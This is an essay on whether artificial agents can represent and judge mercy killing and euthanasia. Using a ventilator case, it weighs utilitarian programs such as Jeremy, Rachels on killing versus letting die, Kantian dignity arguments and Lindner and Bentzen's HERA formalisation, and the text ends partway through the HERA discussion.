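# Can artificial agents reason about mercy killing and euthanasia?

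## What mercy killing is and what a machine would have to represent

Mercy killing is killing someone out of compassion, to end their suffering. Euthanasia, from the Greek for "good death", is the more medical term: someone, usually a doctor, deliberately brings about a person's death for that person's own sake. Machine ethics is the attempt to build artificial agents, such as robots or programs, that make or follow moral judgements. Mercy killing is difficult for such an agent because the two instructions most people would think of giving it, to relieve suffering and not to kill, conflict. Which of them should give way depends largely on what the patient wants and why the person ending their life is doing so.

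### Definitions and disputes about them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voluntary Euthanasia* ties the definition to the beliefs and motive of the person who acts. That person must believe that the patient's life is so bad, or will very soon become so bad, that the patient would be better off dead, and must bring about the death to benefit the patient. An heir who gives a lethal injection for the money commits murder, even if it ends just as much pain. In assisted suicide, someone else supplies the means, but the patient takes the last step by swallowing the drug or starting the device. Radbruch, Leget and colleagues (2015), in *Euthanasia and physician-assisted suicide*, a white paper for the European Association for Palliative Care, see no difference between euthanasia and assisted suicide in how the decision comes about, only in who carries it out.

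Euthanasia is voluntary if the person asks to die, non-voluntary if she cannot express a wish (an infant, say, or a patient in a coma), and involuntary if she could consent but does not, or objects. Brock, in *Voluntary Active Euthanasia*, requires a clearly competent patient who makes a "fully voluntary and persistent request". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also counts euthanasia as voluntary when the patient is no longer competent but left instructions in advance, or when an authorised proxy chooses as she would have chosen. Some cases are still hard to classify, because the labels do not separate what a person wants from what other people can find out about it. Nobis, in *Euthanasia, or Mercy Killing*, imagines a patient who wants to die but is too paralysed to communicate even by blinking, and another who wanted doctors to keep her body alive in a coma but whose wish nobody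 knows.

Euthanasia is also divided by method. Active euthanasia causes death by an act such as an injection. In passive euthanasia, doctors let the patient die by withholding or withdrawing treatment that would have prolonged life. LibreTexts' *Euthanasia*, a chapter of an ethics textbook, treats any combination of method and decision-maker as possible.

Much of the medical profession rejects this scheme. Radbruch and colleagues consider "passive euthanasia" a contradiction in terms, and they class killing a patient who has not consented as murder, not euthanasia. Their definition drew high agreement over five rounds of consultation with experts and palliative care associations, but no consensus, mainly because respondents disliked the word "killing". The World Medical Association's *Declaration on Euthanasia and Physician-Assisted Suicide* (2019), which firmly opposes both practices, likewise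 limits the term "euthanasia" to cases where the patient has decision-making capacity and asks for it. The German ethics reference centre DRZE also includes treatment that merely accepts a shorter life as a possible consequence of reducing suffering. A doctor who sedates a dying patient at some risk of hastening her death may therefore be practising euthanasia by the DRZE's definition but not by the WMA's. A programmer who gives a system a single yes-or-no field marked "euthanasia" has taken a side in this dispute, perhaps without noticing. The wider vocabulary, with separate terms for the wish and the method, suits a machine better because it leaves the moral verdict open.

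### Two kinds of moral theory

Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one with the best total outcome for everyone's welfare. A utilitarian does not object to killing as such, but weighs the welfare that a death removes against the misery that it prevents. Nobis gives the simplest version of the argument, which is that a patient out of her misery is better off, and so is the world as a whole. If so, speed also matters, and LibreTexts concludes that a painless injection may be easier to defend than a slow death from dehydration or infection. But because the total includes everyone, the use of resources matters too. The same chapter presents an argument based on a patient in a persistent vegetative state whose care cost about $250,000 a year, money that might do more good elsewhere. A utilitarian program could recommend death on that ground alone, but this would not be a mercy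 killing, because the reason would not be the patient's own good.

Deontological ethics holds that duties or rights require or forbid some acts, such as intentionally killing the innocent, whatever their outcome. Deontologists disagree, though, about a patient who asks to die. Nobis argues on Kantian lines that letting her die respects her decisions about her own life, and that keeping her alive against her will uses her as a means to other people's ends. David Velleman also starts from Kant but reaches the opposite conclusion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He holds that a person's well-being matters only because she herself has value as a rational being, so nobody may destroy her for the sake of her well-being, even at her competent request. Rules against killing often come with the principle of double effect, which permits a harm as a proportionate side effect but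 never as the aim or the means. Under that principle, a doctor may relieve pain with a drug that she foresees will shorten life, but may not give the same drug in order to end life. The encyclopedia objects that the principle restricts only bad effects, so it does not forbid a death that does the patient no harm.

### What makes a machine an ethical agent

People can mean very different things when they call a machine ethical. James Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) set out a classification that is still in use, and Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses its value for regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act. The lowest category is ethical impact agents, machines whose actions do good or harm whether or not anyone intended it. Moor's example is a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design.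 Examples are an aircraft with a device that warns the pilot when the ground is too close and a hospital ventilator with a disconnection alarm. The ventilator behaves acceptably, but nothing in it represents why a patient should go on breathing. Its alarm would sound even if doctors had disconnected the patient at her own request.

An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information in a variety of situations, apply general principles to it and work out a reasonable resolution when the principles conflict. Moor describes such an agent as acting *from* ethics and not merely according to it. Full ethical agents, such as normal adult humans, make these judgements too, but they also have consciousness, free will and intentionality, which is the capacity for mental states that are about something. Moor thought that researchers should aim for explicit agents, since full agents might never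 exist and implicit ones were not enough.

The boundaries are less sharp than the four names suggest. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allowed that implicit and explicit agents may differ only in degree, and that an explicit agent need only "act as if it had" general principles. The boundary between explicit and full agents is more contentious. Moor reported in his original 2006 article that many people see a sharp division there, either because they think only full agents can be ethical agents or because they think no machine could become a full agent. He later answered with an analogy to chess, which a program without consciousness or free will plays well, provided that it receives the right information and processes it well.

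The analogy with chess works better for some parts of ethics than for others. A chess move is the same move whatever the player's motive, but a killing is a mercy killing only if it is done out of compassion. A machine might therefore pick the right option every time and still never perform a mercy killing. Whether a machine could be moved by compassion is disputed. An explicit agent in Moor's sense still seems to be enough for judging what doctors and relatives do.

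### The ventilator case

Suppose a woman with an incurable illness has about 20 days to live. A ventilator breathes for her, and she feels that she is suffocating. In version 1 of the case, she repeatedly asks to die. In version 2, she is visibly distressed but cannot state a wish. In version 3, she feels the same distress and wants to live. In each version, her doctors can give her a lethal injection, withdraw the ventilator, use deep sedation (drugs that keep her unconscious to relieve her distress, at some risk of hastening her death) or continue treatment.

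That makes twelve combinations of wish and option, and the moral description changes from one to the next although the physical facts hardly do. The injection is voluntary active euthanasia if the woman asks to die. If she wants to live, it is involuntary euthanasia, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds ought to be unlawful however honourable the motive. Removing the ventilator at her request respects a competent patient's well-established right to refuse treatment, but if she wants to live, hardly anyone would describe the same act as letting her die. Continued treatment is what she wants in version 3 but is imposed on her in version 1. Sedation may end the felt suffocation in all three versions, but it doesn't give the woman who asked to die what she asked for, and it takes from the woman who wants to live whatever conscious time she had left.

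A program needs at least seven kinds of information to keep these combinations apart.

| What the program must encode | What it would otherwise confuse |
|---|---|
| The suffering | A patient who feels she is suffocating and one who is at ease on the same machine |
| The prognosis | A patient with 20 days to live and one who may recover |
| The wish | A patient who asks to die and one who wants to live |
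| The capacity behind the wish | A settled request and one that comes from confusion or clinical depression |
| The causal route to death | Death from an injection and death from the disease once the ventilator has gone |
| The aim | Sedation to relieve distress and sedation to bring on death |
| The motive | An injection out of compassion and the same injection for an inheritance |

Suffering includes more than pain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pain is a less important reason for Dutch patients who request euthanasia than other troubles, such as the loss of their independence. Some people find dependence on a machine itself unbearable, which a pain score would miss. How much the prognosis matters depends on the law. Oregon requires a terminal illness, as Radbruch and colleagues note, while the Dutch statute requires unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement.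 The woman on the ventilator, with 20 days left, meets both tests, but a program built around one test would give wrong answers where the other applies.

The wish has to be enduring, so the program needs a history of what she said and when, and in version 2 it also needs a place for an advance directive or a proxy's judgement. It should also distinguish "no wish" from "no wish that anyone can detect", or it will misdescribe Nobis's paralysed patient. Capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a choice about one's own treatment, is harder to represent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presumes that adults have it and puts the burden of proof on whoever denies it, which a programmer could write as a default value. But the same entry adds that nobody should assume a truly voluntary and enduring wish in a person who is in severe pain or confused by the drugs that relieve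 it. Both points apply to the woman who asks to die, because she is an adult and feels that she is suffocating. Her suffering is the reason to grant her request and also a reason to doubt it, and a program that stores her capacity and her suffering in separate fields will miss that connection unless a programmer adds it.

A program can represent the causal route with a causal model, which lists actions, their consequences and the links between them, and can check that model against a moral rule. But someone still has to specify the links. The encyclopedia compares a doctor who unplugs a respirator with one who fails to replace its empty oxygen supply, and suggests that calling the first an act and the second an omission may often be a matter of convenient description. If so, a rule that distinguishes killing from letting die will give verdicts that depend on how the person entering the case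 describes it.

A plan gives some evidence of the planner's aims. Deep sedation alone is consistent with trying to relieve distress. But if doctors sedate a patient and also withhold artificial nutrition, the best explanation, according to the encyclopedia, is that they mean to end her life. A program could draw the same inference from the combination of steps.

Motive is harder to detect, because a compassionate killer and a greedy one both aim at the death. Nobis retells a story by the philosopher James Rachels in which an aunt who stands to inherit goes to drown her small nephew, finds him already drowning in the bath, and watches without helping. Few people would think better of her because she didn't touch him. Motive sometimes matters in law as well. Radbruch and colleagues note that Switzerland punishes assistance with suicide only if the motive is selfish, and that prosecution in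 England and Wales is less likely if compassion was the suspect's whole motive.

Philosophers occasionally state their conditions in a form that looks easy to program. For passive euthanasia, Nobis proposes that if someone is dying and in horrible pain and suffering, nothing can relieve it, she wants to die and says so, and informed, thoughtful and caring people agree that she would be better off, then it can be permissible to let her die. The logic is simple, but it is hard to decide whether the conditions hold, especially the last, which relies on other people's judgment. The conclusion also permits letting her die without requiring it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a patient's request cannot compel a doctor to act against the doctor's own moral or professional values. The program therefore needs at least three outputs, "forbidden", "permitted" and "required", rather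 than just yes or no.

### Representing, judging and deciding

People discussing machines and mercy killing tend to treat three questions as one: whether a machine can represent the act, whether it can judge the act well, and whether anyone should let it decide.

A program represents mercy killing in the sense that matters here if it stores the seven kinds of information and keeps the twelve combinations distinct. It doesn't need to evaluate any of the combinations.

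Good judgement requires verdicts that hold up in cases nobody programmed in advance. Moor wanted to test machines for it empirically, one area at a time, as people do with human advisers. He preferred to examine a machine's justifications rather than count how often it agrees with humans, because humans disagree so much about ethics. That approach suits euthanasia particularly well, since a program that agrees with the World Medical Association about the injection will disagree with Dutch law, and neither fact shows whether it reasons well. In 2009, when programs coped badly outside narrow domains, Moor considered the lack of common-sense knowledge the most serious objection to ethical machines.

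Being competent to make a decision does not give a machine permission to make it. In Moor's example, a robot might be perfectly able to choose a woman's next meal, and she could still justifiably prefer to choose it herself. The same is more plainly true of a patient who asks to die or one who wants to live, because each has a claim to make the decision, however much the machine improves. Moor also saw cases that favour the machine, such as triage after a disaster, where human decision-makers may be too biased or disorganised to be fair. A patient who cannot state a wish is a little closer to those cases, since someone else has to choose for her and could choose badly. Even then, a machine might give the doctors its judgement and reasons without controlling the ventilator. Moor counted such advisers as part of the subject. Many people object to a machine that decides, but their objection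 may be to its authority, whatever they think of its judgement.

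## Weighing suffering against life: the utilitarian calculation

Utilitarianism is probably the easiest moral theory to write as a program, because it already describes a procedure. The program lists the available actions, estimates how each one would affect everyone's welfare, and picks the action with the best total. A commentary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes such theories, which judge acts by their consequences, as inherently algorithmic. For the woman on the ventilator, this means comparing her remaining suffering with the value of any life she might still have.

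### Jeremy

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes an early program of this kind, Jeremy, named after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. It follows hedonistic act utilitarianism, which holds that the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone equally. The user enters an action and the name of a person it affects, then chooses one of five levels of pleasure, from +2 (very pleasurable) to −2 (very displeasurable), and one of three likelihoods, which the program stores as 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Jeremy multiplies the two numbers, adds up the products for everyone the action affects, and displays the action with the highest total. If two actions tie, it displays both as equally right.

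Bentham's own list of relevant factors was longer. Teaching notes from Lander University give it as intensity, duration, certainty, propinquity (how soon the pleasure or pain comes), fecundity (whether more of the same will follow) and purity (whether the opposite will follow). Jeremy's simplified input screen omits even duration, but the Andersons' full version of the algorithm includes it:

Total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

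The sum runs over every person affected, and the program repeats it for each possible action.

Leaving out duration matters a great deal near the end of life. On Jeremy's screen, continued treatment for the woman on the ventilator is very likely to be very displeasurable, which gives −2 × 0.8 = −1.6. Death scores 0, so the program chooses death. A user who worries that the prognosis may be wrong could enter the woman a second time, as "not very likely" to find the outcome very pleasurable. That adds only 0.4, because the program gives years of recovered life no more weight than 20 days of suffocation. Restoring duration would produce the opposite error. The menu's lowest likelihood is 0.2, and few doctors would give a dying patient a one-in-five chance of recovery, so the program would nearly always choose treatment.

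### The ventilator case in numbers

A finer scale avoids both problems. The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose each day of feeling suffocated is worth −5, so 20 days of continued treatment are worth −100. A dead person has no experiences, good or bad, so death is worth 0. If the prognosis is certain, a lethal injection spares the woman 100 units of suffering, and she loses nothing of value.

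Now suppose that the prognosis is wrong with probability p, and that in that case she recovers to a life worth +3,000, which might be 1,000 days at +3 each. Then:

Continued treatment = (1 − p) × (−100) + p × 3,000 = 3,100p − 100

The injection still scores 0, because it ends her life whether or not the doctors were right. Killing her scores higher than keeping her alive only when p is below 100/3,100, or about 3.2%, because a mistaken death loses 30 times as much welfare as a correct one saves.

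Killing has the higher expected utility when p, the probability of recovery, is below S/(S + R), where S is the suffering that death would prevent and R is the value of recovery. The threshold is 25% for a patient facing 200 days of the same suffering, but about 0.3% for a patient facing two days. So the nearer a patient is to death, the more certain her doctors have to be that she won't recover, because there is less suffering left to prevent. This is an odd result for anyone who thinks euthanasia is easiest to justify in the last days of life, although doctors are also less likely to be wrong by then.

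Deep sedation changes the comparison. If an unconscious day is worth 0 and sedation leaves recovery possible, the total for sedation is 3,000p.

| Chance that the prognosis is wrong | Continued treatment | Lethal injection | Deep sedation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | −69 | 0 | +30 |
| 5% | +55 | 0 | +150 |

Sedation is as good as the injection if recovery is impossible and better if there is any chance of recovery. It is no worse for the patient even if the drugs sometimes hasten death, since the injection kills every patient who would have recovered and sedation kills only some of them. Its advantage over continued treatment is less secure, because if sedation killed one in ten of the patients who would otherwise recover, continued treatment would be better once p rose above 25%.

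Peter Singer (2003), in *Voluntary Euthanasia*, views sedation less favourably. He finds it hard to see any advantage over euthanasia, because in either case the patient has no experiences and never wakes up. Sedation also uses resources, and the family cannot begin to grieve until the patient dies. But he is discussing terminal sedation without tube feeding, which he says is always followed by death within a few days. The figures in the table assume that doctors keep ventilating and feeding the woman, so they can still discover a mistaken prognosis.

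Singer's point about the family does affect the result, because the sum includes everyone. If waiting for her death lowers her relatives' welfare by 2 units a day for 20 days, the injection scores higher than sedation whenever p is below 40/3,000, or about 1.3%. A program that adds up everyone's welfare may therefore choose killing even though sedation is at least as good for the woman herself.

Anderson and colleagues thought that a machine might follow this theory better than people do, since it would do the arithmetic strictly, treat everyone impartially and consider all the possible actions. Considering all the actions is particularly important here, because with a 1% chance of error, a program that compares only treatment and injection will recommend killing, but it won't if sedation is also an option (at least if it leaves out the relatives). Jeremy compares only the actions that its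 user enters, so the user has to think of including sedation.

### Putting the patient's wish back

None of these figures depends on what the woman wants. Her prognosis and distress are the same whether she asks to die, cannot state a wish or wants to live, so the program gives the same verdict in all three versions. If nobody has entered sedation as an option and the prognosis is fairly certain, the program recommends killing her even when she wants to live.

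A defender of the program could reply that wishes affect experience. Refusing a woman's request to die may make her days worse, at −6 instead of −5, while a woman who wants to live may enjoy her family's visits enough to raise her days to −4. The error thresholds would then be about 3.8% and 2.6%, so killing the woman who wants to live still scores higher if the doctors are 98% sure. Her wish counts only as far as it changes how she feels. Anderson and colleagues gave up hedonistic act utilitarianism for the related reason that it can permit violations of a person's rights, such as killing one person to save five, whenever the total comes out higher.

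Singer's preference utilitarianism is a more thorough repair. It holds that the right act satisfies more preferences than it thwarts, weighted by how much each matters to the person who holds it. Singer prefers it to the hedonistic version because many people would willingly accept less happiness for something else they care about, and he sees no good grounds for telling well-informed people that their considered choices are mistaken. In *Justifying Voluntary Euthanasia*, he lists four reasons why killing a person is normally wrong: it makes others fear for their own lives, thwarts the victim's desire to go on living, violates a right to life that rests on the ability to have that desire, and fails to respect an autonomous decision. He then asks whether any of these counts against killing someone who has a painful, incurable disease and wishes to die. In his 2003 article, he argues that they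 mostly become reasons in favour. For instance, a death on request threatens nobody else, and knowing that help is available may relieve other patients' fear of a bad death.

The repair works if we consider only the woman. She wants the suffocation to stop, and she also wants to live. If she has thought about both and still wants to live, that desire is the stronger one, so her own preferences can't justify killing her. The same reasoning supports the request in version 1. The repair can fail when other people's preferences are counted. If a second patient needs the ventilator and wants to live just as much, the two preferences cancel out, and the wishes of a few relatives could decide the matter. Preference utilitarianism gives the woman's wish a weight, possibly a very large one, but other people's preferences can still outweigh it.

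Singer gets closer to a veto by adding John Stuart Mill's view that individuals are the best judges and guardians of their own interests, but he admits that utilitarianism does not imply this view and that a utilitarian might disagree with it. Furlan (2024), in *James Rachels and the morality of euthanasia*, makes a similar criticism of Rachels, who also relied on preferences. Furlan argues that Rachels's account could easily justify murder and that his appeal to autonomy undermines the calculation it is supposed to support. The argument from fear doesn't solve the problem either, because it explains the wrong of a murder by its effect on the survivors. As Furlan points out, a community still feels that a serious injustice has occurred even when the police catch the killer at once and nobody else is in danger.

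A programmer would also have to decide which preferences to count. Singer discusses a Dutch psychiatrist, Boudewijn Chabot, who in 1991 helped a severely depressed 50-year-old woman with no physical illness to die. The courts convicted him only because no other doctor had examined her, and they accepted that unbearable mental suffering could justify euthanasia if nothing else would relieve it. Singer thinks they were right. A hedonistic utilitarian considers how bad the suffering is and whether anything can relieve it, regardless of its source. Preference utilitarians may disagree, because some count the preferences a person actually has and others count those she would have in a normal state of mind. Singer doubts that these hypothetical preferences should decide the matter if she is very unlikely to return to that state. Yet he would not help a lovesick teenager to die, because the teenager's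 wish to die will probably pass. A program therefore needs some measure of how long such a wish would last.

In version 2 the program has no stated wish to weigh. Batôt and Belli (2025), in *Algorithmic care*, apply Singer's ethics to predictive software for dying patients. On his view, they explain, the preferences of a self-conscious being count most, but where the ability to form them is absent or diminished, the decision depends on the expected balance of pleasure and pain. Pauer-Studer, in *Peter Singer on Euthanasia*, describes Singer's method as a rather direct application of preference utilitarianism, but in version 2 the classical theory would supply the verdict, and the program would return to the original sum. The woman on the ventilator cannot state a wish, but she may well have one. If she does, a program that treats her as having no preferences will apply the wrong half of the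 theory. Batôt and Belli insist that a statistical estimate cannot replace a preference, because a preference gets its authority from the person's own reflection. The program would then have little to rely on except her earlier statements and the people who know her.

Rule utilitarianism judges an act by whether it follows the rule that would have the best consequences if people generally followed it. It can support something like a right to life. Peped's *Peter Singer on euthanasia* (2012) explains that, for Mill, to have a right is to have something society ought to defend, and the only reason he gave for defending it was general utility. A rule that let doctors kill unwilling patients whenever the utilitarian calculation favoured it would frighten everyone who might need a hospital and increase the harm from mistaken prognoses. A rule that allowed killing only at a competent patient's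 request would avoid most of that harm.

The details of such a rule can exclude people it is meant for. Batôt and Belli report that Singer's conditions for voluntary euthanasia include a free and rational decision, confirmation by two physicians that the suffering is severe and cannot be relieved, and a written request, with two witnesses, at least thirty days in advance. The woman who asks to die has 20 days left to live. Unless she wrote her request earlier, a program that applied the conditions strictly would have to refuse her, although her suffering is clearly the kind they describe.

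Whether a rule permitting voluntary euthanasia has good consequences is partly an empirical question. Opponents predict a slippery slope from killing on request to killing without it. Singer cites a Dutch government study that found doctors ended patients' lives without their consent in about 0.8% of all deaths, and a second survey five years later that found no significant increase. Similar surveys in places where euthanasia was then illegal found higher rates, 3.5% in Australia (in a study that Singer co-wrote) and 3% in the Flemish part of Belgium. These figures are good evidence against the claim that the Dutch policy had produced unusual abuse, but weaker evidence that legalisation protects patients, because the countries may have differed in many other ways and the figures are more than twenty years old.

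The usual philosophical objection, which J.J.C. Smart made famous, is that a rule utilitarian has no reason to follow a rule when breaking it would do more good. If she adds an exception for every such case, the rule will give the same verdicts as adding up the good and harm of each act. This objection may have less force against a program than against a person. Someone who installs the same software in a hundred hospitals is choosing a rule, because every copy will apply it and patients will eventually learn what it is. An exception that allowed killing unwilling patients would then apply in every hospital, and patients would know about it and be afraid.

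The rule-utilitarian repair protects the woman in version 3 more firmly than the other repair does. But her protection still depends on how other people would react, and the repair doesn't imply that killing her would wrong her.

### Killing and letting die

Doctors could also end the woman's life by withdrawing the ventilator. In a utilitarian calculation, how death is caused does not matter in itself, so withdrawal and injection differ only in what they cause people to feel. Rachels defends this position in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975), though he does not present his argument as utilitarian. He was criticizing a policy the American Medical Association adopted in 1973, which condemned mercy killing but allowed doctors to stop extraordinary treatment when death was imminent.

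He begins with a man dying of throat cancer, in pain that doctors can no longer control, who asks for an end to it. If doctors only withhold treatment, he may take longer to die and suffer more than he would after a lethal injection. So once they have decided not to prolong his agony, the injection seems the better choice. The woman who asks to die could be in the same position, because removing the ventilator without first sedating her might make her suffocation worse until she died.

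Rachels's second argument is that the distinction makes life and death depend on irrelevant facts. In the 1970s, parents and doctors sometimes let a baby with Down's syndrome die by refusing a simple operation for a blocked intestine, while a baby with the same syndrome and no blockage lived. Rachels takes no position on whether those lives were worth preserving. He argues that the parents and doctors were really making a judgement about Down's syndrome, so the blockage should not have decided whether the baby lived.

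The third argument is the famous one, and Nobis's story of the aunt at the bath is a version of it. In Rachels's original, Jones, like the aunt, lets a child drown so that he can inherit, while Smith drowns a child for the same reason. This is the only difference between the cases, and Jones seems no better than Smith. Rachels concludes that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself, so a doctor who humanely lets a patient die is in the same moral position as one who humanely gives a lethal injection. In *Killing and Starving to Death* (1979), he called the general claim the Equivalence Thesis.

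In *Fifty years of killing and letting die*, Räsänen and Häyry (2024) argue that the mistake is to apply the bathroom case to the hospital. Jones was obliged to save the child, so letting him die was already wrong, whereas a doctor who withdraws a ventilator at a competent patient's request does something permissible. Even if killing and letting die are equally bad when both are wrong, they may not be equally acceptable when one of them is right. This is a serious problem for the argument as a defence of euthanasia, because the woman's right to refuse treatment gives doctors an independent reason to withdraw her ventilator, and that right doesn't obviously include a right to an injection. However, the reply shows only that the cases of Smith and Jones cannot establish that the injection is right, which leaves open whether it is wrong.

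Other critics say that Rachels attacked the wrong distinction. According to an article in the Human Life Review, *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, the traditional view forbids intentionally ending a life by any method, but allows doctors to stop extraordinary treatment even when they foresee that the patient will die. On that reading, Jones is as guilty as Smith because both wanted the child dead, so the bath cases are not evidence against the traditional view. Rachels had already claimed that stopping such treatment *is* intentionally ending a life, since it would otherwise have no point. That claim seems too broad, because a doctor might stop a treatment simply because it was painful or the patient had refused it. But some doctors do stop treatment so that the patient will die, and the traditional view implies that they act wrongly, as do those who give lethal injections. Lee goes further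 in *Against the intention-based objection to euthanasia*, arguing that intending to cause death is not enough, by itself, to make euthanasia impermissible.

Rachels gave intention almost no role in judging acts. Furlan quotes a later example in which Rachels describes a grandson and granddaughter who do the same thing, the grandson with an honourable intention and the granddaughter with a dishonourable one. Rachels denies that this difference could make his act right and hers wrong. A utilitarian program has the same limitation. If an heir and a compassionate doctor would give the same injection with the same results, the program calculates the same sum for both, so it cannot distinguish a mercy killing from a murder for money.

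The two methods also differ in what can happen if the doctors are wrong. Rachels says that if the patient's illness was curable, the decision would be equally regrettable with either method. That is true once she has died, but before then she might start breathing for herself when the ventilator was removed, whereas she would have no chance of surviving the injection. In the earlier calculation, if a quarter of mistaken cases survived withdrawal, withdrawal would gain 750p, or 7.5 units when p is 1%, which could outweigh an hour or two of extra distress. A utilitarian can accept this and keep the Equivalence Thesis, because the difference lies in the consequences of each method in a particular case. It still means that a program should not treat withdrawal and injection as the same option.

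### Measuring welfare near death

All these calculations need numbers for welfare, and it isn't clear where a programmer would find them. Furlan complains that neither Rachels nor Singer explains how to carry out the maximisation that his theory requires. He also quotes Brock's observation that moral philosophers have paid surprisingly little attention to whether such calculations are possible even in principle. The utilitarian L.W. Sumner answered, in effect, that people do compare life with death, so the comparison must be possible somehow. Even if he is right, a programmer would still have to specify how to make it.

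Health economists have a method that partly answers this. They usually set full health at 1 and death at 0, and they let people rate some states below 0, meaning worse than death. One way to find such a value is to ask how much good time a person would want in return for enduring the bad time. In the ventilator case, if a suffocating day is worth −5 and a good day +3, as in the illustrative numbers, the woman would accept 20 days on the ventilator in exchange for about 33 good days afterwards. If she would want a whole year instead, each suffocating day is worth about −55, and the threshold for a mistaken prognosis rises from 3.2% to about 27%. A sensible person might give either answer. Some people might refuse any amount of good time, in which case the method yields no finite number. Economists often limit how far below 0 a state can go so that a few extreme answers do not dominate the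 average.

The result also depends on who rates the life. People who live with a serious disability often rate their lives much higher than outsiders expect. They may have adapted in ways that outsiders fail to imagine, or they may have lowered their standards, in which case philosophers disagree about how much their ratings should count. This gap can reverse the verdict. Suppose a man who uses a ventilator at home has 1,000 days left and rates each at +1, while a healthy stranger would guess −1. His future is worth +1,000 by his own ratings but −1,000 by the stranger's, and a hedonistic program that used the stranger's ratings would recommend killing someone who is content with his life. The doctors and parents who let babies with Down's syndrome die were also relying on an outsider's view of what those lives would be like.

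Mill's advice to trust the person's own judgement would correct this for the man at home and for the woman in versions 1 and 3, but not in version 2, where somebody else has to supply the number. Her visible distress is good evidence that her days are bad, which is all the case for sedating her requires. The case for killing her requires that they be worse than death, and her distress is much weaker evidence of that.

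## Rules against killing, written as code

A utilitarian program judges a lethal injection by the total welfare it produces, so the patient's objection can only count as one factor in that total. A deontological program checks the act against a rule. Few people want the simplest rule against killing, "never cause a death", because it would stop doctors from withdrawing a ventilator at a patient's request, which many opponents of euthanasia accept. These opponents rely on rules that make finer distinctions, and two of them, Kant's ban on using people merely as means and the principle of double effect, have been implemented in working software.

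### Kant on choosing to die

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant held that we must treat humanity, in ourselves as well as in others, never merely as a means but always also as an end. One of his examples is a man who wants to kill himself to escape his misery. Kant thought this man would be using a person, himself, merely as a means of keeping his condition tolerable until his life was over. The man's consent doesn't change this, because Kant denied that a human being is a thing anyone may dispose of, even when that human being is oneself.

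Both sides of the modern debate appeal to this rule, though Michael Cholbi, a philosopher who works on Kant and suicide, thinks Kant would have been shocked to be cited in support of assisted dying. David Velleman warns in *Against the Right to Die* that "dignity" and "autonomy" do not always have Kant's meaning in medical ethics. For Kant, persons have dignity because they are rational, so they keep it even when they depend on tubes and machines, a condition a nurse might call undignified.

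Velleman makes his main argument in *A Right of Self-Termination?* (1999). He separates two principles that defenders of assisted suicide tend to combine. The first is that a person may shorten her life to make it better, and the second is that people should generally defer to her judgement of what is good for her. He accepts the second but denies that she may end her life just to gain benefits or avoid harms. Following Stephen Darwall, he defines what is good for a person as what it would be rational to want for her sake. Her good therefore matters only if she has value herself, much as the means to a goal matter only if the goal does, and Velleman concludes that nobody can weigh her good against her value. He compares ending one's life for such benefits to selling oneself into slavery, which he thinks is wrong even if the seller benefits.

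Frances Kamm objects that a person whose whole life is focused on unbearable pain could "decline the honor of being a person". Velleman replies that a person can refuse an honour because it is something she receives, but her dignity is a value in her whether or not she wants it. This fairly answers Kamm's wording, but Darwall's definition seems to leave room for a different objection. Someone who cares about a dying woman in agony may want her suffering to end for her sake, even if that means her death. If it is rational to want this, then concern for her is a reason to favour her death, and acting on it does not trade her value for anything else.

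Velleman's conclusion is also narrower than a ban on euthanasia. He rejects ending a life merely because it no longer offers the person enough, but he accepts that hastening death is sometimes permissible, and he is undecided about whether the law should allow assisted suicide. His objection does not cover a death chosen to protect a person's dignity, for instance when pain or dementia is about to destroy the rational capacities on which that dignity depends.

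Critics doubt that dignity can support this exception. Hershenov (2016) argues that it cannot do the "lethal work" that Velleman needs from it. He adds that if dignity depends on rational capacities, it gives no reason even to cure people who have lost them to dementia, if a cure existed. The permission could also become a duty. In *Non-voluntary Euthanasia*, Swazo discusses a father who asked his government to allow his son, who had muscular dystrophy, to be put to death. Swazo reconstructs an argument that the son, foreseeing the loss of his rationality, would be obliged to authorise his own death. He rejects it, partly because the son could still reason and decide for himself. *Suicide, Euthanasia and Human Dignity* (2001) rejects Velleman's dignity argument but leaves open whether suicide and active euthanasia are wrong for some other reason. Cholbi keeps the Kantian framework but defends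 some self-interested suicides. In his view, people who can no longer form any conception of their own happiness have lost part of what gives rational agents their dignity.

If the woman on the ventilator asks to die because her remaining days contain nothing she values, Velleman's argument counts against her request. It may not if the feeling of suffocation has left her hardly able to think. The prognosis, the injection and even the words of her request could be the same in both cases, so a program that followed Velleman would need a record of her reasons.

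### Bob's suicide

In *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, Lindner and Bentzen (2018) turned Kant's rule into a test that a computer can run. The test is part of HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agent), a software library of moral principles for robots. Lindner and Bentzen describe the test as a reconstruction of Kant's central idea and don't claim that it is the correct interpretation of his text.

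The programmer describes a situation in a causal model whose variables are all true or false. The model includes the actions, their consequences and the equations that connect them. It also includes background facts, the goals of each action, the people who count morally (including the agent), and whether each action or consequence helps or harms each of them. In one simple example, a light goes on if a person presses the switch and the bulb isn't broken, and the person can read if the light is on.

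Causes in these models are but-for causes. One event is a but-for cause of another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. To test this, the program sets the first variable to false, ignores the equation that would normally determine it, and recalculates everything that depends on it. The moral terms then have exact definitions:

- An action treats a person **as an end** if at least one of its goals affects her positively and none of its goals affects her negatively.
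- An action treats a person **as a means, on Reading 1**, if the action itself, or something it causes, affects her and also causes one of the goals.
- An action treats a person **as a means, on Reading 2**, if the action itself, or anything it causes, affects her at all.

The program permits an action if everyone the action treats as a means is also treated as an end. On either reading, a person can be a means even if all the action's effects on her are good. In one of Lindner and Bentzen's examples, Bob gives Alice flowers only because seeing Alice thrilled will make Celia happy. Everyone gains, but the program forbids the gift because none of Bob's goals benefits Alice. If Bob adds Alice's happiness to his goals, the program permits it.

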